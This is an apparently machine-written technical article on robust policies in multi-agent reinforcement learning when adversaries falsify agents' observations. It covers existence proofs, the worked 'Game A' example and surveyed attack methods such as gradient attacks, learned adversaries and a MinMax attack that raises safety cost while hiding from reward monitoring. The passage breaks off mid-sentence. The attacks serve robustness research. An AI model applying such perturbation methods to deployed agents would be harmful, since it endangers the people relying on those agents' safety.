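# Robust policies under adversarial state perturbations in multi-agent reinforcement learning: solution concepts and when they exist

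## The setting: agents that act on falsified observations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment. In the cooperative case they share one goal, like a team of robots that must spread out over a set of targets. Sensors err and attackers can tamper with them, but training methods usually assume that the agents see the state correctly. A small change in a neural network's input can lead it to a very different action.

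A robust policy, in this setting, is one that still does well when an adversary falsifies what each agent observes without changing the true state. It is hard to define "does well" precisely. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) showed that two familiar definitions can fail to have any solution: a joint policy that is best from every state, and an equilibrium that holds at every state, meaning that no agent or adversary can gain by changing only its own policy. A third definition, a joint policy with the highest worst-case return averaged over starting states, always has a solution if the game is finite.

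*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents cross a plane towards separate goals. If the blue agent knows where the green agent is, it steers around it. If it receives a false position for the green agent, it takes a straight line that looks safe and crashes. The false observation causes the crash only by changing the blue agent's action, since it does not move either agent itself.

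### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent picks an action $a$ in the current state $s$ and receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes the MDP as a model of an agent with complete knowledge of the state, an assumption that fails when an adversary falsifies the agent's observations.

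A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ when it sees state $s$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy may spread it over several. Both kinds are memoryless as written here, because the probabilities depend only on the current $s$, not on the time step or the history.

Comparing policies requires a single score for a whole stream of rewards, usually the discounted return $\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 69 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.99)=100$.

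The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big).$$

The value of a state is the expected reward now plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Every finite MDP has a policy that achieves the highest possible value from every state at once, without using memory or randomness. People who work with MDPs usually rely on this fact without noticing.

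With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). Each of the $n$ agents picks an action, and the transition depends on the joint action $a=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$. In general, each agent has its own reward function, but in the fully cooperative case all agents receive the same team reward.

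If the agents share a reward and all see the true state, the problem is in principle much like one with a single agent. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a designer can treat the team as one agent whose action is the joint action, solve the resulting MDP by standard methods, and give each member its part of the joint policy. So a policy that is best from every state exists here too.

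### The state-adversarial Markov game

The idea of an adversary that changes only the observation comes from the single-agent case. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in which an adversary replaces the state the agent sees with a nearby one while the environment still moves on from the true state. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and hits a wall. It also found that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same definition.

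Han and colleagues extend it to teams. Their state-adversarial Markov game has these parts:

- A set of agents $\{1,\dots,n\}$, and one adversary for each agent.
- A set $\mathcal{S}$ of states, each of which describes the whole system, and a probability distribution $\Pr(s_0)$ over starting states.
- For each agent $i$, a set $\mathcal{A}^i$ of actions.
- One reward function $r(s,a)$ for the whole team, which depends on the true state and the joint action.
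- Transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, which also depend on the true state.
- For each agent $i$ and each true state $s$, an admissible set $\mathcal{P}^i_s\subseteq\mathcal{S}$: the states that adversary $i$ may show to agent $i$ when the truth is $s$.
- A discount factor $\gamma$.

The perturbed state $\rho^i$ is the state that adversary $i$ shows agent $i$. It may be the true state $s$, since the admissible set always contains $s$. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi^i(a^i|\rho^i)$ takes only the perturbed state as input, while adversary $i$'s policy $\chi^i(\rho^i|s)$ takes the true state. We write $\pi$ for the agents' policies together and $\chi$ for the adversaries'.

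One time step then runs as follows.

1. The environment is in the true state $s$, and every adversary sees it.
2. Each adversary $i$ draws a perturbed state $\rho^i$ from its policy, within the admissible set, and shows it to agent $i$.
3. Each agent $i$ reads $\rho^i$ and draws an action $a^i$ from $\pi^i(\cdot|\rho^i)$.
4. The team carries out the joint action $a$ and earns $r(s,a)$.
5. The environment moves to a new true state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, and the next step begins there.

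The adversaries do not directly intervene in steps 4 and 5. They also commit to their choices in step 2, before any agent has drawn an action. An adversary may know that an agent plays each of two actions half the time, but it cannot know which one the agent will draw.

For a fixed pair of policies the value of a state is again an expected discounted return, and the recursion needs only one change:

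$$V_{\pi,\chi}(s)=\sum_{\rho}\chi(\rho|s)\sum_a \pi(a|\rho)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V_{\pi,\chi}(s')\Big).$$

The value now also averages over what the adversaries show, and $\rho$ replaces $s$ in the agents' policy. The reward and the transition still depend on the true $s$. The agents choose $\pi$ to maximize this value, and the adversaries choose $\chi$ to minimize it.

The difficulty of the game depends on the admissible sets. Zhang and colleagues warn that the problem can become trivial if the adversary has no limit, and they treat the set as a neighbourhood of the true state, such as all states within a sensor's margin of error. When states are vectors of numbers, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) and most related work use a ball in the $L_\infty$ norm, which lets the adversary shift every coordinate, each by at most a fixed amount.

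The sets can differ between agents. Han and colleagues give an example with two agents and three states. When the true state is $s_1$, the first adversary may show $s_1$ or $s_2$, and the second may show $s_1$ or $s_3$. In three of the four possible pairs of observations, the agents see different states. The one-agent theory doesn't simply carry over, because teammates may act on conflicting observations of the same state, whereas a single agent has only one observation per step. The agents also can't share what they see, because each policy depends only on its own perturbed state. The probability of a joint action is the product $\prod_i \pi^i(a^i|\rho^i)$, so any randomisation is independent across agents.

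The definition makes two restrictive choices that matter later. One is that all agents share a reward. If each agent had its own reward and its own adversary trying to reduce it, the adversaries would be playing a game among themselves even with the agents' policies held fixed, and there might be no single worst perturbation to guard against. He et al. define a closely related game with separate rewards, but their proof that it has an equilibrium also assumes a shared one.

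The other restriction is that policies are memoryless. Han and colleagues adopt it to keep the computation tractable and acknowledge that it can make the agents perform worse. Amato notes that in ordinary problems with partial observation, policies that react to a single observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history.

Much other work on robustness perturbs something other than the agent's observations. A robust MDP, as Zhang and colleagues explain, assumes the worst transition probabilities from a set, which suits a robot whose mass or arm length differs from the one in training. In an ordinary two-player Markov game, the opponent's action changes the true state. In the robust Markov games that Han and colleagues survey, the uncertainty concerns rewards, transitions or the behaviour of partners. In all three settings, the agent still sees the true state before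 it acts. Methods built on a policy that takes the true state as input lack that input when observations are falsified.

### Game A

The smallest useful example has two agents, two states $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ for each agent. The joint action matters only in whether the two agents choose the same action. Han and colleagues use this game, called Game A here, for several of their arguments.

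| True state | Joint action | Reward to the team | Next true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | actions match | 1 | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | actions differ | 0 | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | actions differ | 1 | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$ | actions match | 0 | $s_1$ |

The discount factor is 0.99. Each adversary may show either state regardless of the true state, so every admissible set is $\{s_1,s_2\}$ and an observation alone does not rule out either state.

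Without adversaries, the agents should choose the same action in $s_1$ and different actions in $s_2$. From $s_1$, they earn 1 and move to $s_2$, where they stay and earn 1 at every step. The value is 100 from either state, and no policy can do better because the reward never exceeds 1 per step.

The agents can achieve this optimum if agent 1 always chooses $a_1$, while agent 2 chooses $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. Agent 1 then ignores its observation, and coordination depends on what agent 2 observes. Suppose the true state is $s_2$ and adversary 2 shows $s_1$. Agent 2 then plays $a_1$, so the actions match, the team earns nothing, and the true state moves to $s_1$, regardless of what adversary 1 does.

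### What changes when the adversary is fixed

False observations are sometimes harmless. Suppose the adversaries follow a fixed one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that each true state always appears under the same false name and no two states share a name. Han and colleagues prove that the game is then an ordinary Markov game. The proof renames everything: if $\chi(s)$ is the label shown in state $s$, define new rewards and transitions by

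$$r_{\text{new}}(\chi(s),a)=r(s,a),\qquad p_{\text{new}}(\chi(s')\,|\,\chi(s),a)=p(s'|s,a),$$

and rename the starting states in the same way. Agents trained in the renamed game lose nothing, because each label still identifies one true state. In Game A, if the adversaries always swap the two names, the team just has to match on reading $s_2$ and differ on reading $s_1$.

Other fixed rules destroy information. If an adversary shows $s_1$ in both states of Game A, the observation gives its agent no information about the true state. Any fixed rule, whether or not it is one-to-one or random, turns the game into a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a team whose members each have only a partial view. In Amato's definition, a Dec-POMDP has agents, states, actions, transitions and a shared reward, as above, plus a set of possible observations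 for each agent and an observation function, which gives the probability of each joint observation. To convert the game, Han and colleagues use the states as the possible observations and set the observation function equal to the adversaries' policy, so that $O(\rho|s)=\chi(\rho|s)$ for admissible $\rho$ and zero otherwise.

Amato reports that finding an optimal policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete when agents may use their whole history. In practice, the computation required grows roughly doubly exponentially, whereas an MDP can be solved in polynomial time. The task is still well defined, because the observation function is part of the problem's description, like the transition probabilities, and doesn't change with the agents' policies.

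In the state-adversarial game, the observation function depends on the adversary's policy. Kaplowitz and colleagues draw the same distinction in the one-agent case, between fixed observation probabilities and probabilities that depend on an opponent's policy. Game A shows why the difference can't be ignored. Take two Dec-POMDPs, one in which both agents always see the true state and one in which both always see the states swapped. The best policy for the first has the agents choose matching actions when they observe $s_1$ and different actions when they observe $s_2$. The best policy for the second does the reverse. Solving either Dec-POMDP doesn't tell us which policy to adopt when an adversary will pick the observation function afterwards.

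A designer could attach probabilities to the two functions and solve the mixture as one larger Dec-POMDP. The resulting policy would do well on average over the two, but the adversary need not choose between them with those probabilities. If it minimises the team's return, it will swap the states against the first policy and report them truthfully against the second.

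## Finding the worst perturbation of a fixed policy

Before comparing joint policies, we need a way to score a single one against an adversary. Hold the agents' policy $\pi$ fixed and let the adversaries choose $\chi$ with full knowledge of it. The worst-case value of $\pi$ from state $s$ is the lowest expected discounted return that they can force:

$$\bar V_\pi(s)=\min_{\chi}V_{\pi,\chi}(s).$$

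The formula takes a separate minimum at each state, so the most harmful adversary could in principle depend on the starting state. Han and colleagues call an adversary policy optimal against $\pi$ if it reaches the minimum from every state at once. They prove that every $\pi$ in a finite game has such an adversary.

### The adversary's own decision process

Once $\pi$ is fixed, the agents are just a mechanism that turns perturbed states into actions, and an adversary can treat that mechanism as part of the environment. The proof imagines a single joint adversary who picks the perturbed states of all the agents together. This adversary faces an MDP with the same states and discount factor as the game. An action in state $s$ is a joint perturbed state $\rho=(\rho^1,\dots,\rho^n)$, with each $\rho^i$ taken from the admissible set $\mathcal{P}^i_s$. The reward and the transition probabilities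 are

$$\hat r(s,\rho)=-\sum_a \pi(a|\rho)\,r(s,a),\qquad \hat p(s'|s,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a|\rho)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

Both formulas average over the joint actions the agents may draw after reading $\rho$. The minus sign makes every unit of team reward a loss for the adversary.

If the adversary follows $\chi$ in this MDP, its value satisfies

$$\hat V_\chi(s)=\sum_\rho \chi(\rho|s)\sum_a \pi(a|\rho)\Big(-r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_\chi(s')\Big).$$

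Multiplying both sides by $-1$ shows that $-\hat V_\chi$ satisfies the same recursion as the team's value $V_{\pi,\chi}$. With both policies fixed and $\gamma<1$, the recursion has only one solution, so $V_{\pi,\chi}=-\hat V_\chi$. Like every finite MDP, the adversary's MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state at once. That policy minimizes the team's value from every state, so it is an optimal adversary.

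The argument works because the adversary sees the true state and the agents are memoryless. If the agents remembered earlier observations, the same pair of true and perturbed states could lead to different actions at different times, and the state of the adversary's MDP would have to include the agents' memory. Against memoryless agents, the adversary gains nothing from using memory or randomness, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy that uses neither.

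The worst-case value therefore has its own Bellman equation:

$$\bar V_\pi(s)=\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{P}_s}\sum_a \pi(a|\rho)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\bar V_\pi(s')\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_s$ is the set of all admissible joint perturbed states. For a single agent, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the right-hand side is a contraction: put in two different guesses for the values, and the largest gap between them shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$. Repeating the calculation from any starting guess thus converges to the worst-case value. The same holds for a team, because the joint adversary is a single decision-maker.

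### Separate adversaries lose nothing

The game's separate adversaries can lower the team's value as far as a joint adversary can, even though only the joint adversary can correlate its perturbations, for instance by tossing one coin to decide which of two agents to deceive. The joint adversary has a deterministic optimal policy, which assigns to each true state $s$ one fixed list of perturbed states $(\rho^1,\dots,\rho^n)$. Every separate adversary sees $s$, so adversary $i$ can choose $\rho^i$ without any message from the others.

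The adversaries do need to agree on a plan beforehand. Suppose that in Game A both agents play $a_1$ on reading $s_1$ and $a_2$ on reading $s_2$. When the true state is $s_1$, the adversaries want the actions to differ, so exactly one of them should lie. If both lie, both agents play $a_2$, the actions match and the team earns its reward. If each adversary independently lies half the time, the team still earns the reward in half of all visits to $s_1$. If they agree that adversary 1 alone lies in $s_1$ and that both tell the truth in $s_2$, the team earns nothing from either state.

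### The calculation on Game A

Under the policy that is optimal in Game A without adversaries, agent 1 always plays $a_1$, while agent 2 plays the same action as agent 1 when it observes $s_1$ and a different action when it observes $s_2$. Since agent 1 ignores its observation, the adversary's MDP has only four distinct cases.

| True state | Shown to agent 2 | Joint action | Adversary's reward | Next true state |
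|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $s_1$ | match | $-1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | differ | 0 | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | $s_2$ | differ | $-1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$ | $s_1$ | match | 0 | $s_1$ |

The adversary can get a reward of at most 0 per step, and it achieves this by always showing the wrong state. Swapping the two observations for both agents, as Han and colleagues do, has the same effect. Starting from either state, the team earns nothing and ends up stuck in $s_1$. The policy's worst-case value is therefore 0 from each state, compared with 100 with true observations.

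Iterating the Bellman equation from a guess of 100 for both states gives the same answer. In $s_1$, reporting the true state gives $1+0.99\times100=100$ and lying gives $0.99\times100=99$, so the minimum is 99. The same is true in $s_2$. Each further round multiplies both values by 0.99, so they fall to about 50 after 69 rounds, fall below 1 after 459, and converge to 0.

Testing this policy only against random noise would make it look more robust than it is. If the second adversary shows each state with probability 0.5, the actions match half the time in both states, and the team earns 0.5 per step on average. This gives a value of 50, half the policy's value without perturbation.

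### Attacks in games too large to solve

The exact calculation goes through every true state and every joint perturbed state. If each of five adversaries may show any of ten states, there are 100,000 joint perturbations per true state. When observations are images or lists of real numbers, nobody can enumerate the perturbations, so attackers look for an approximate minimum.

Any admissible attack $\chi$ satisfies $V_{\pi,\chi}(s)\ge\bar V_\pi(s)$, so the policy's score under an attack is, up to sampling error, an upper bound on its worst-case value. A low score therefore proves that the policy is fragile, but a fragile policy can still score high if the attack is weak.

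A guarantee of robustness needs a lower bound on the policy's value under perturbation. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper gives one for a single agent. The largest loss of value over all states is at most $\alpha$ times the largest change that an admissible perturbation can make to the agent's action probabilities, where $\alpha=2\big[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]\max|r|$. The change is measured in total variation (the biggest difference in the probability of any set of actions). With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802. A policy's value can't fall by more than 100 in such a problem, so the bound is informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about 0.005. Few policies are likely to be that steady without special training.

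**Gradient steps.** The cheapest attacks come from image classification. The attacker picks a loss $L$ that rises as the agent's choice of action gets worse, and computes how $L$ changes with each coordinate of the observation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then takes one step of the largest allowed size $\epsilon$ in every coordinate:

$$\hat s=s+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big).$$

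Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the observation back to the nearest admissible point whenever a step leaves the admissible set. Both methods need the policy network's gradients, and some versions also need a critic, a network that estimates future returns.

Even a perfect solution to this one-step problem can miss the worst case, because the attacker treats each step separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks myopic. Suppose an agent stays in a state where it earns 1 per step. One false observation makes it stand idle and earn 0. Another makes it earn 1 now but walk into a trap, where it gets $-1$ at every later step. An attacker who minimises the immediate reward keeps the agent idle, for a value of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trap gives $1-0.99\times100=-98$. An attacker using a critic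 would find this trap, but critics usually estimate returns without further attacks, so the attacker can still miss harm that requires two false observations in a row.

**Learned perturbations.** The adversary's problem is an MDP, so an attacker can also use reinforcement learning to search for the worst perturbation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this as part of ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which also trains the agent against the attacker. A second network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation vector. The program adds the vector to the state, moves the result into the admissible set if necessary, and shows it to the agent. The network's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker needs no gradients from the policy, but it must run the policy many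 times and see its rewards.

The experiments used simulated robots that learn to move forward, trained with the standard algorithm PPO and no defence. The scores are average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic gradient | Largest change in action | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
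| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 1759 | 268 | $-872$ |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 1836 | 489 | $-660$ |

Robust Sarsa, the strongest of the earlier attacks, uses gradients from a critic trained specifically for the attack. It brought Ant and HalfCheetah almost to a standstill, while the learned attack made them walk backwards. The ordinary critic attack did no more damage than random noise on two of the four robots. An evaluation using only the ordinary critic attack would have given an upper bound of 4934 on Ant's worst-case return, which is actually at most $-872$.

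Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their attack, because the proof of an optimal adversary covers exact solutions of the adversary's MDP, and a neural network trained on samples may be far from one. In a small gridworld, they could solve the MDP exactly. The adversary could shift the observed position by only one cell, but it still repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. The agent used a table of actions instead of a neural network, so the weakness lay in the policy itself.

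A learned attacker has to search over perturbations with as many dimensions as the observations, which becomes impractical with images. Sun and colleagues' PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) avoids much of this search by choosing the action first. A false observation does harm only by changing the agent's action probabilities. In an Atari game the agent has at most 18 actions, so 18 probabilities are enough to describe the full effect of a perturbed image at one step.

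PA-AD splits the attack accordingly. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the action probabilities. An "actor", which involves no learning, then searches for the admissible observation that pushes them furthest in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always lies on the outer boundary of the set of action probabilities the adversary can induce, so the search can ignore weaker pushes.

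Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an "optimal formulation" if every exact solution of its objective is an optimal adversary, whatever the environment, policy and budget. PA-AD and the learned attack from ATLA meet this condition. Sun and colleagues prove that four common types of heuristic attack can fail it. The condition concerns only the objective, so it doesn't guarantee that training finds the solution. PA-AD requires knowledge of the policy network, but the ATLA attacker does not. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD beat earlier attacks across their Atari and robot tasks, which means that the policies' scores under those earlier attacks were still above the worst-case value.

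### Two attacks on teams

With several agents, the attacker also has to choose whom to deceive and predict how teammates will react. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested random noise, gradient attacks and learned attacks on observations, applying each to all agents with a small budget or to a single agent with a larger one. They found that robustness often does not carry over from one kind of disturbance to another, or from attacks on the whole group to attacks on one member, so a good score against one attack is weak evidence of how a policy performs in the worst case.

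*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies teams that must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The attacker tries to raise the cost without lowering the reward, so that anyone monitoring only the reward notices nothing. It perturbs the observations of only a few randomly chosen agents, and it has access to the global state, the policies and the critics.

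The MinMax Attack first picks target actions for the deceived agents that maximise the critic's estimate, assuming the other agents respond, within limits, in the way that lowers it most. It then uses projected gradient steps to find false observations that bring the deceived agents' policies close to those actions. One version uses a critic for safety cost and the other uses a critic for reward.

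The main test was a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents and a perturbation budget of 0.06 per coordinate. For a team trained with the safe algorithm MAPPO-Lag, the cost version of the attack raised the average safety cost per episode from 0.0 to 8.3 with one agent deceived, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. With three agents deceived, the reward was 626.6, slightly above the 618.7 without an attack, so an attack designed only to minimise reward would not have targeted this damage. The best competing attack reached a cost of 18.6, while random noise and the attack that maximises the change in action left the cost at 0.0.

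The existence proof carries over if the attacker aims only to maximise the safety cost. That cost replaces $-r$, and the admissible set of every undeceived agent contains only the true state. If the attacker must also preserve reward, the proof may not carry over, because the best policy under that constraint may have to randomise, and the argument for splitting a joint adversary relied on a deterministic optimum.

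Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that their attack misses the worst case. When two or three agents were attacked, it was strongest at a budget of around 0.06, and larger budgets did not always help. An exact attack can't get weaker as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed under a smaller budget is still allowed under a larger one. Part of the shortfall may come from the critic, which predicts future cost under the unattacked policy, so the attacker chooses each perturbation as if the agents would observe the true state from the next step on.

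*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker much less information. Its method, AdapAM, uses the agents' observations and actions but not their networks. At each step, a learned policy selects one agent and a harmful action for it, and its reward is the negative of the team's. The attacker needs gradients to find an observation that triggers the action, so it first trains proxy agents to imitate the real ones. It then computes the false observation on the proxy and shows it to the real agent. The method still makes the strong assumption that the attacker can control the chosen agent's actions during the attacker's training.

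Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with four other attacks in eight environments: four StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. In a StarCraft battle with eight marines, AdapAM cut the average reward from 20 to 9.57 and the win rate from 100% to 0%. It did the most damage to undefended teams in six of the eight environments. In the other two, the largest StarCraft battles, MASafe did more damage by perturbing every agent's observation at random. In the battle of 27 marines against 30, AdapAM reduced the reward from 19.24 to 13.87 and MASafe reduced it to 13.19.

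MASafe's perturbations in that battle were also about twice as large, with a largest coordinate of 0.39 against 0.19. If the admissible sets allow perturbations of 0.39 on every agent, both scores are upper bounds on the worst case, and MASafe's 13.19 is the tighter one. If they allow only 0.19, only the other score, 13.87, is a valid bound.

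## Why no policy need be best from every state

Once every joint policy has a worst-case value, it seems natural to look for the policy with the highest one. But a policy has a separate worst-case value for each starting state, and the policy that does best from one state may do badly from another. Han and colleagues define a totally optimal policy as a joint policy $\pi^*$ that wins every one of these comparisons:

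$$\bar V_{\pi^*}(s)\ge\bar V_\pi(s)\quad\text{for every joint policy }\pi\text{ and every state }s.$$

They prove that some finite games have no such policy.

### Why an ordinary MDP always has one

In an ordinary MDP, suppose policy $\pi$ does better from $s_1$ and policy $\pi'$ does better from $s_2$. We can build a third policy that, in each state, acts like whichever of the two has the higher value there. Let $W(s)$ be that higher value. If the third policy takes one step from $s$ and then receives $W$ at the next state, its expected return is at least $W(s)$, because the policy it copied has value $W(s)$ at $s$ and value at most $W$ at the next state. We can repeat this argument at every later step, so the third policy's value is at least $W(s)$ in every state $s$.

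A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so combining them one after another in this way gives a policy that no deterministic policy beats from any state. Randomising doesn't help, because an average over actions is never better than the best action.

The construction relies on choosing an action for $s_1$ without affecting the choice for $s_2$. In a state-adversarial game, agents respond to observations, so the response to an observation $\rho$ applies in every true state where the adversary may show $\rho$. Changing that response to help in one of those states may do harm in another.

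### Every trade-off in Game A

Han and colleagues prove by contradiction that Game A, where the agents should choose the same action in $s_1$ and different actions in $s_2$, has no totally optimal policy. Agents who always choose different actions get 100 from $s_2$ and 0 from $s_1$, while agents who flip coins get 50 from each. A totally optimal policy would therefore need to get 100 from $s_2$ and more than 0 from $s_1$. To earn anything from $s_1$, the agents must sometimes choose the same action given what they observe there. But the adversaries can show them the same observations in $s_2$, where matching actions earn no reward, so the agents would get less than 100 from $s_2$.

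The calculation below goes beyond theirs and bounds the worst-case values of every policy at once.

For every joint policy $\pi$, there is a blind policy, in which each agent ignores its observation, that does at least as well in the worst case from both states. In this blind policy, each agent always uses the action probabilities that $\pi$ gives for $s_1$. The agents therefore match with the same probability $q$ at every step, and no adversary can affect this. The adversaries can force the same behavior from $\pi$ by always showing both agents $s_1$, whatever the true state, so the worst-case values of $\pi$ are no higher than those of the blind policy. Blind policies can achieve any $q$ from 0 to 1, for example, when agent 1 always plays $a_1$ and agent 2 plays $a_1$ with probability $q$.

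**The values.** Write $V(s_1)$ and $V(s_2)$ for the values of the blind policy. The rewards and moves of Game A, with $\gamma=0.99$, give

$$V(s_1)=q\,\big(1+0.99\,V(s_2)\big)+(1-q)\,0.99\,V(s_1),$$

$$V(s_2)=(1-q)\big(1+0.99\,V(s_2)\big)+q\,0.99\,V(s_1).$$

When we add the two equations, $q$ drops out, leaving $V(s_1)+V(s_2)=1+0.99\,\big(V(s_1)+V(s_2)\big)$. Subtracting the second from the first, with $u=2q-1$, gives $V(s_1)-V(s_2)=u-0.99\,u\,\big(V(s_1)-V(s_2)\big)$. Therefore

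$$V(s_1)+V(s_2)=100,\qquad V(s_1)-V(s_2)=\frac{u}{1+0.99u}.$$

| Probability of matching, $q$ | Value from $s_1$ | Value from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always differ) | 0 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 8.35 | 91.65 |
| 0.01 | 33.56 | 66.44 |
| 0.1 | 48.08 | 51.92 |
| 0.5 (coin-flipping) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 (always match) | 50.25 | 49.75 |

Every blind policy has a total $V(s_1)+V(s_2)$ of exactly 100, and no other policy can have more. Because the difference $V(s_1)-V(s_2)$ rises with $q$ throughout, the highest worst-case value that any policy can reach is about 50.25 from $s_1$ and 100 from $s_2$. A totally optimal policy would need both values, for a total of about 150.25. This exceeds 100, so Game A has no totally optimal policy.

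The values change most near $q=0$ because a team that never matches never leaves its starting state. From $s_2$ it earns 1 at every step, and from $s_1$ it earns nothing. If it matches 1% of the time, it leaves $s_1$ after 100 steps on average, which raises the value at $s_1$ to about 34 and lowers the value at $s_2$ by the same amount.

Since the total is fixed, no blind policy beats another from both states. To choose between them, we need to know where the game is likely to start, and the worst-case expected value uses this information.

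### Deterministic policies do no better

In an MDP, for any policy that randomises there is a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state. Game A shows that this also fails under attack. Each agent can respond to two observations with two actions, so there are 16 deterministic joint policies:

- In two of them, both agents always play the same fixed action. These have worst-case values of about 50.25 and 49.75.
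- In two others, the agents always play different fixed actions, for values of 0 and 100.
- In the remaining 12, at least one agent changes its action with its observation. By changing what that agent reads, its adversary can turn a match into a mismatch or the reverse, so the team earns nothing from either state.

Each of the 16 policies has a value below 50 from at least one state, so none does as well as coin-flipping from both states. Han and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their list of the policies gives too high a value for four in the last group. Those values are based only on whether the agents match when both read the same state, but the adversaries can show them different states.

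Coin-flipping is safe because the chance of a match is one half whatever the adversaries show. But the team also gets only 50 when nobody is attacking it, compared with 100 for the best policy on true observations.

### The same failure with a single agent

The problem doesn't come from having a team. If a single agent chose between "match" and "differ" in Game A, every value in the table would be the same. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues prove non-existence for a single agent with a game of three states arranged in a circle. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. Moving pays 1 in the first state, staying pays 1 in the other two, and the adversary may show any state at any time. (The paper's printed list of transitions contradicts its rewards in places, but its values fit this description.)

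Without an adversary, the agent leaves the first state and then stays, which gives a value of 100 from every state. Against an adversary, the same policy gets 0 from every state. An agent that stays on every observation gets 0 from the first state and 100 from each of the other two, while one that chooses by coin flip gets 50 from all three. Staying on every observation is the only way to guarantee 100 from the second state, but the coin flip does better from the first, so no policy is best from all three.

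The same obstacle also arises without an adversary. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows this for memoryless policies, which respond only to the current observation, in problems where observations are incomplete but not manipulated. In one example, two hidden states produce the same observation, and the agent's only decision is whether to play $A$ or $B$ when it sees that observation. The value of one state is highest if the agent always plays $A$, and the value of the other is highest if it always plays $B$, so no memoryless policy maximises both.

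Another of their examples shows how much return an agent can lose when it can't tell two states apart. In each state, one of two actions gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives $-R$ and leaves it where it is. The action that gives $R$ differs between the states. With $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that sees the state gets a return of 100. A deterministic memoryless agent that can't see it gets at best 1 on the first step, then stays in the other state and gets $-1$ on every later step, for a return of $-98$. Choosing each action with equal probability gives an expected return of 0. Singh and colleagues point out that the gaps between these returns grow without limit as $R$ grows.

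Game A becomes a problem of this kind if the adversaries always show the same observation in both states, even though the sensors could otherwise distinguish them.

Singh and colleagues responded by combining the values into a single number, and they preferred the long-run average reward per step to weighting the values by starting state. They also noted that an agent in the last example could do much better by alternating between the two actions, which requires keeping track of time. The non-existence results in this section apply only to memoryless policies.

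### When a best policy does exist

A totally optimal policy exists if the adversaries can't induce the agents to do anything different. More precisely, suppose that $\pi$ is optimal from every state when nobody perturbs the observations, and that for each agent $i$ and each true state $s$,

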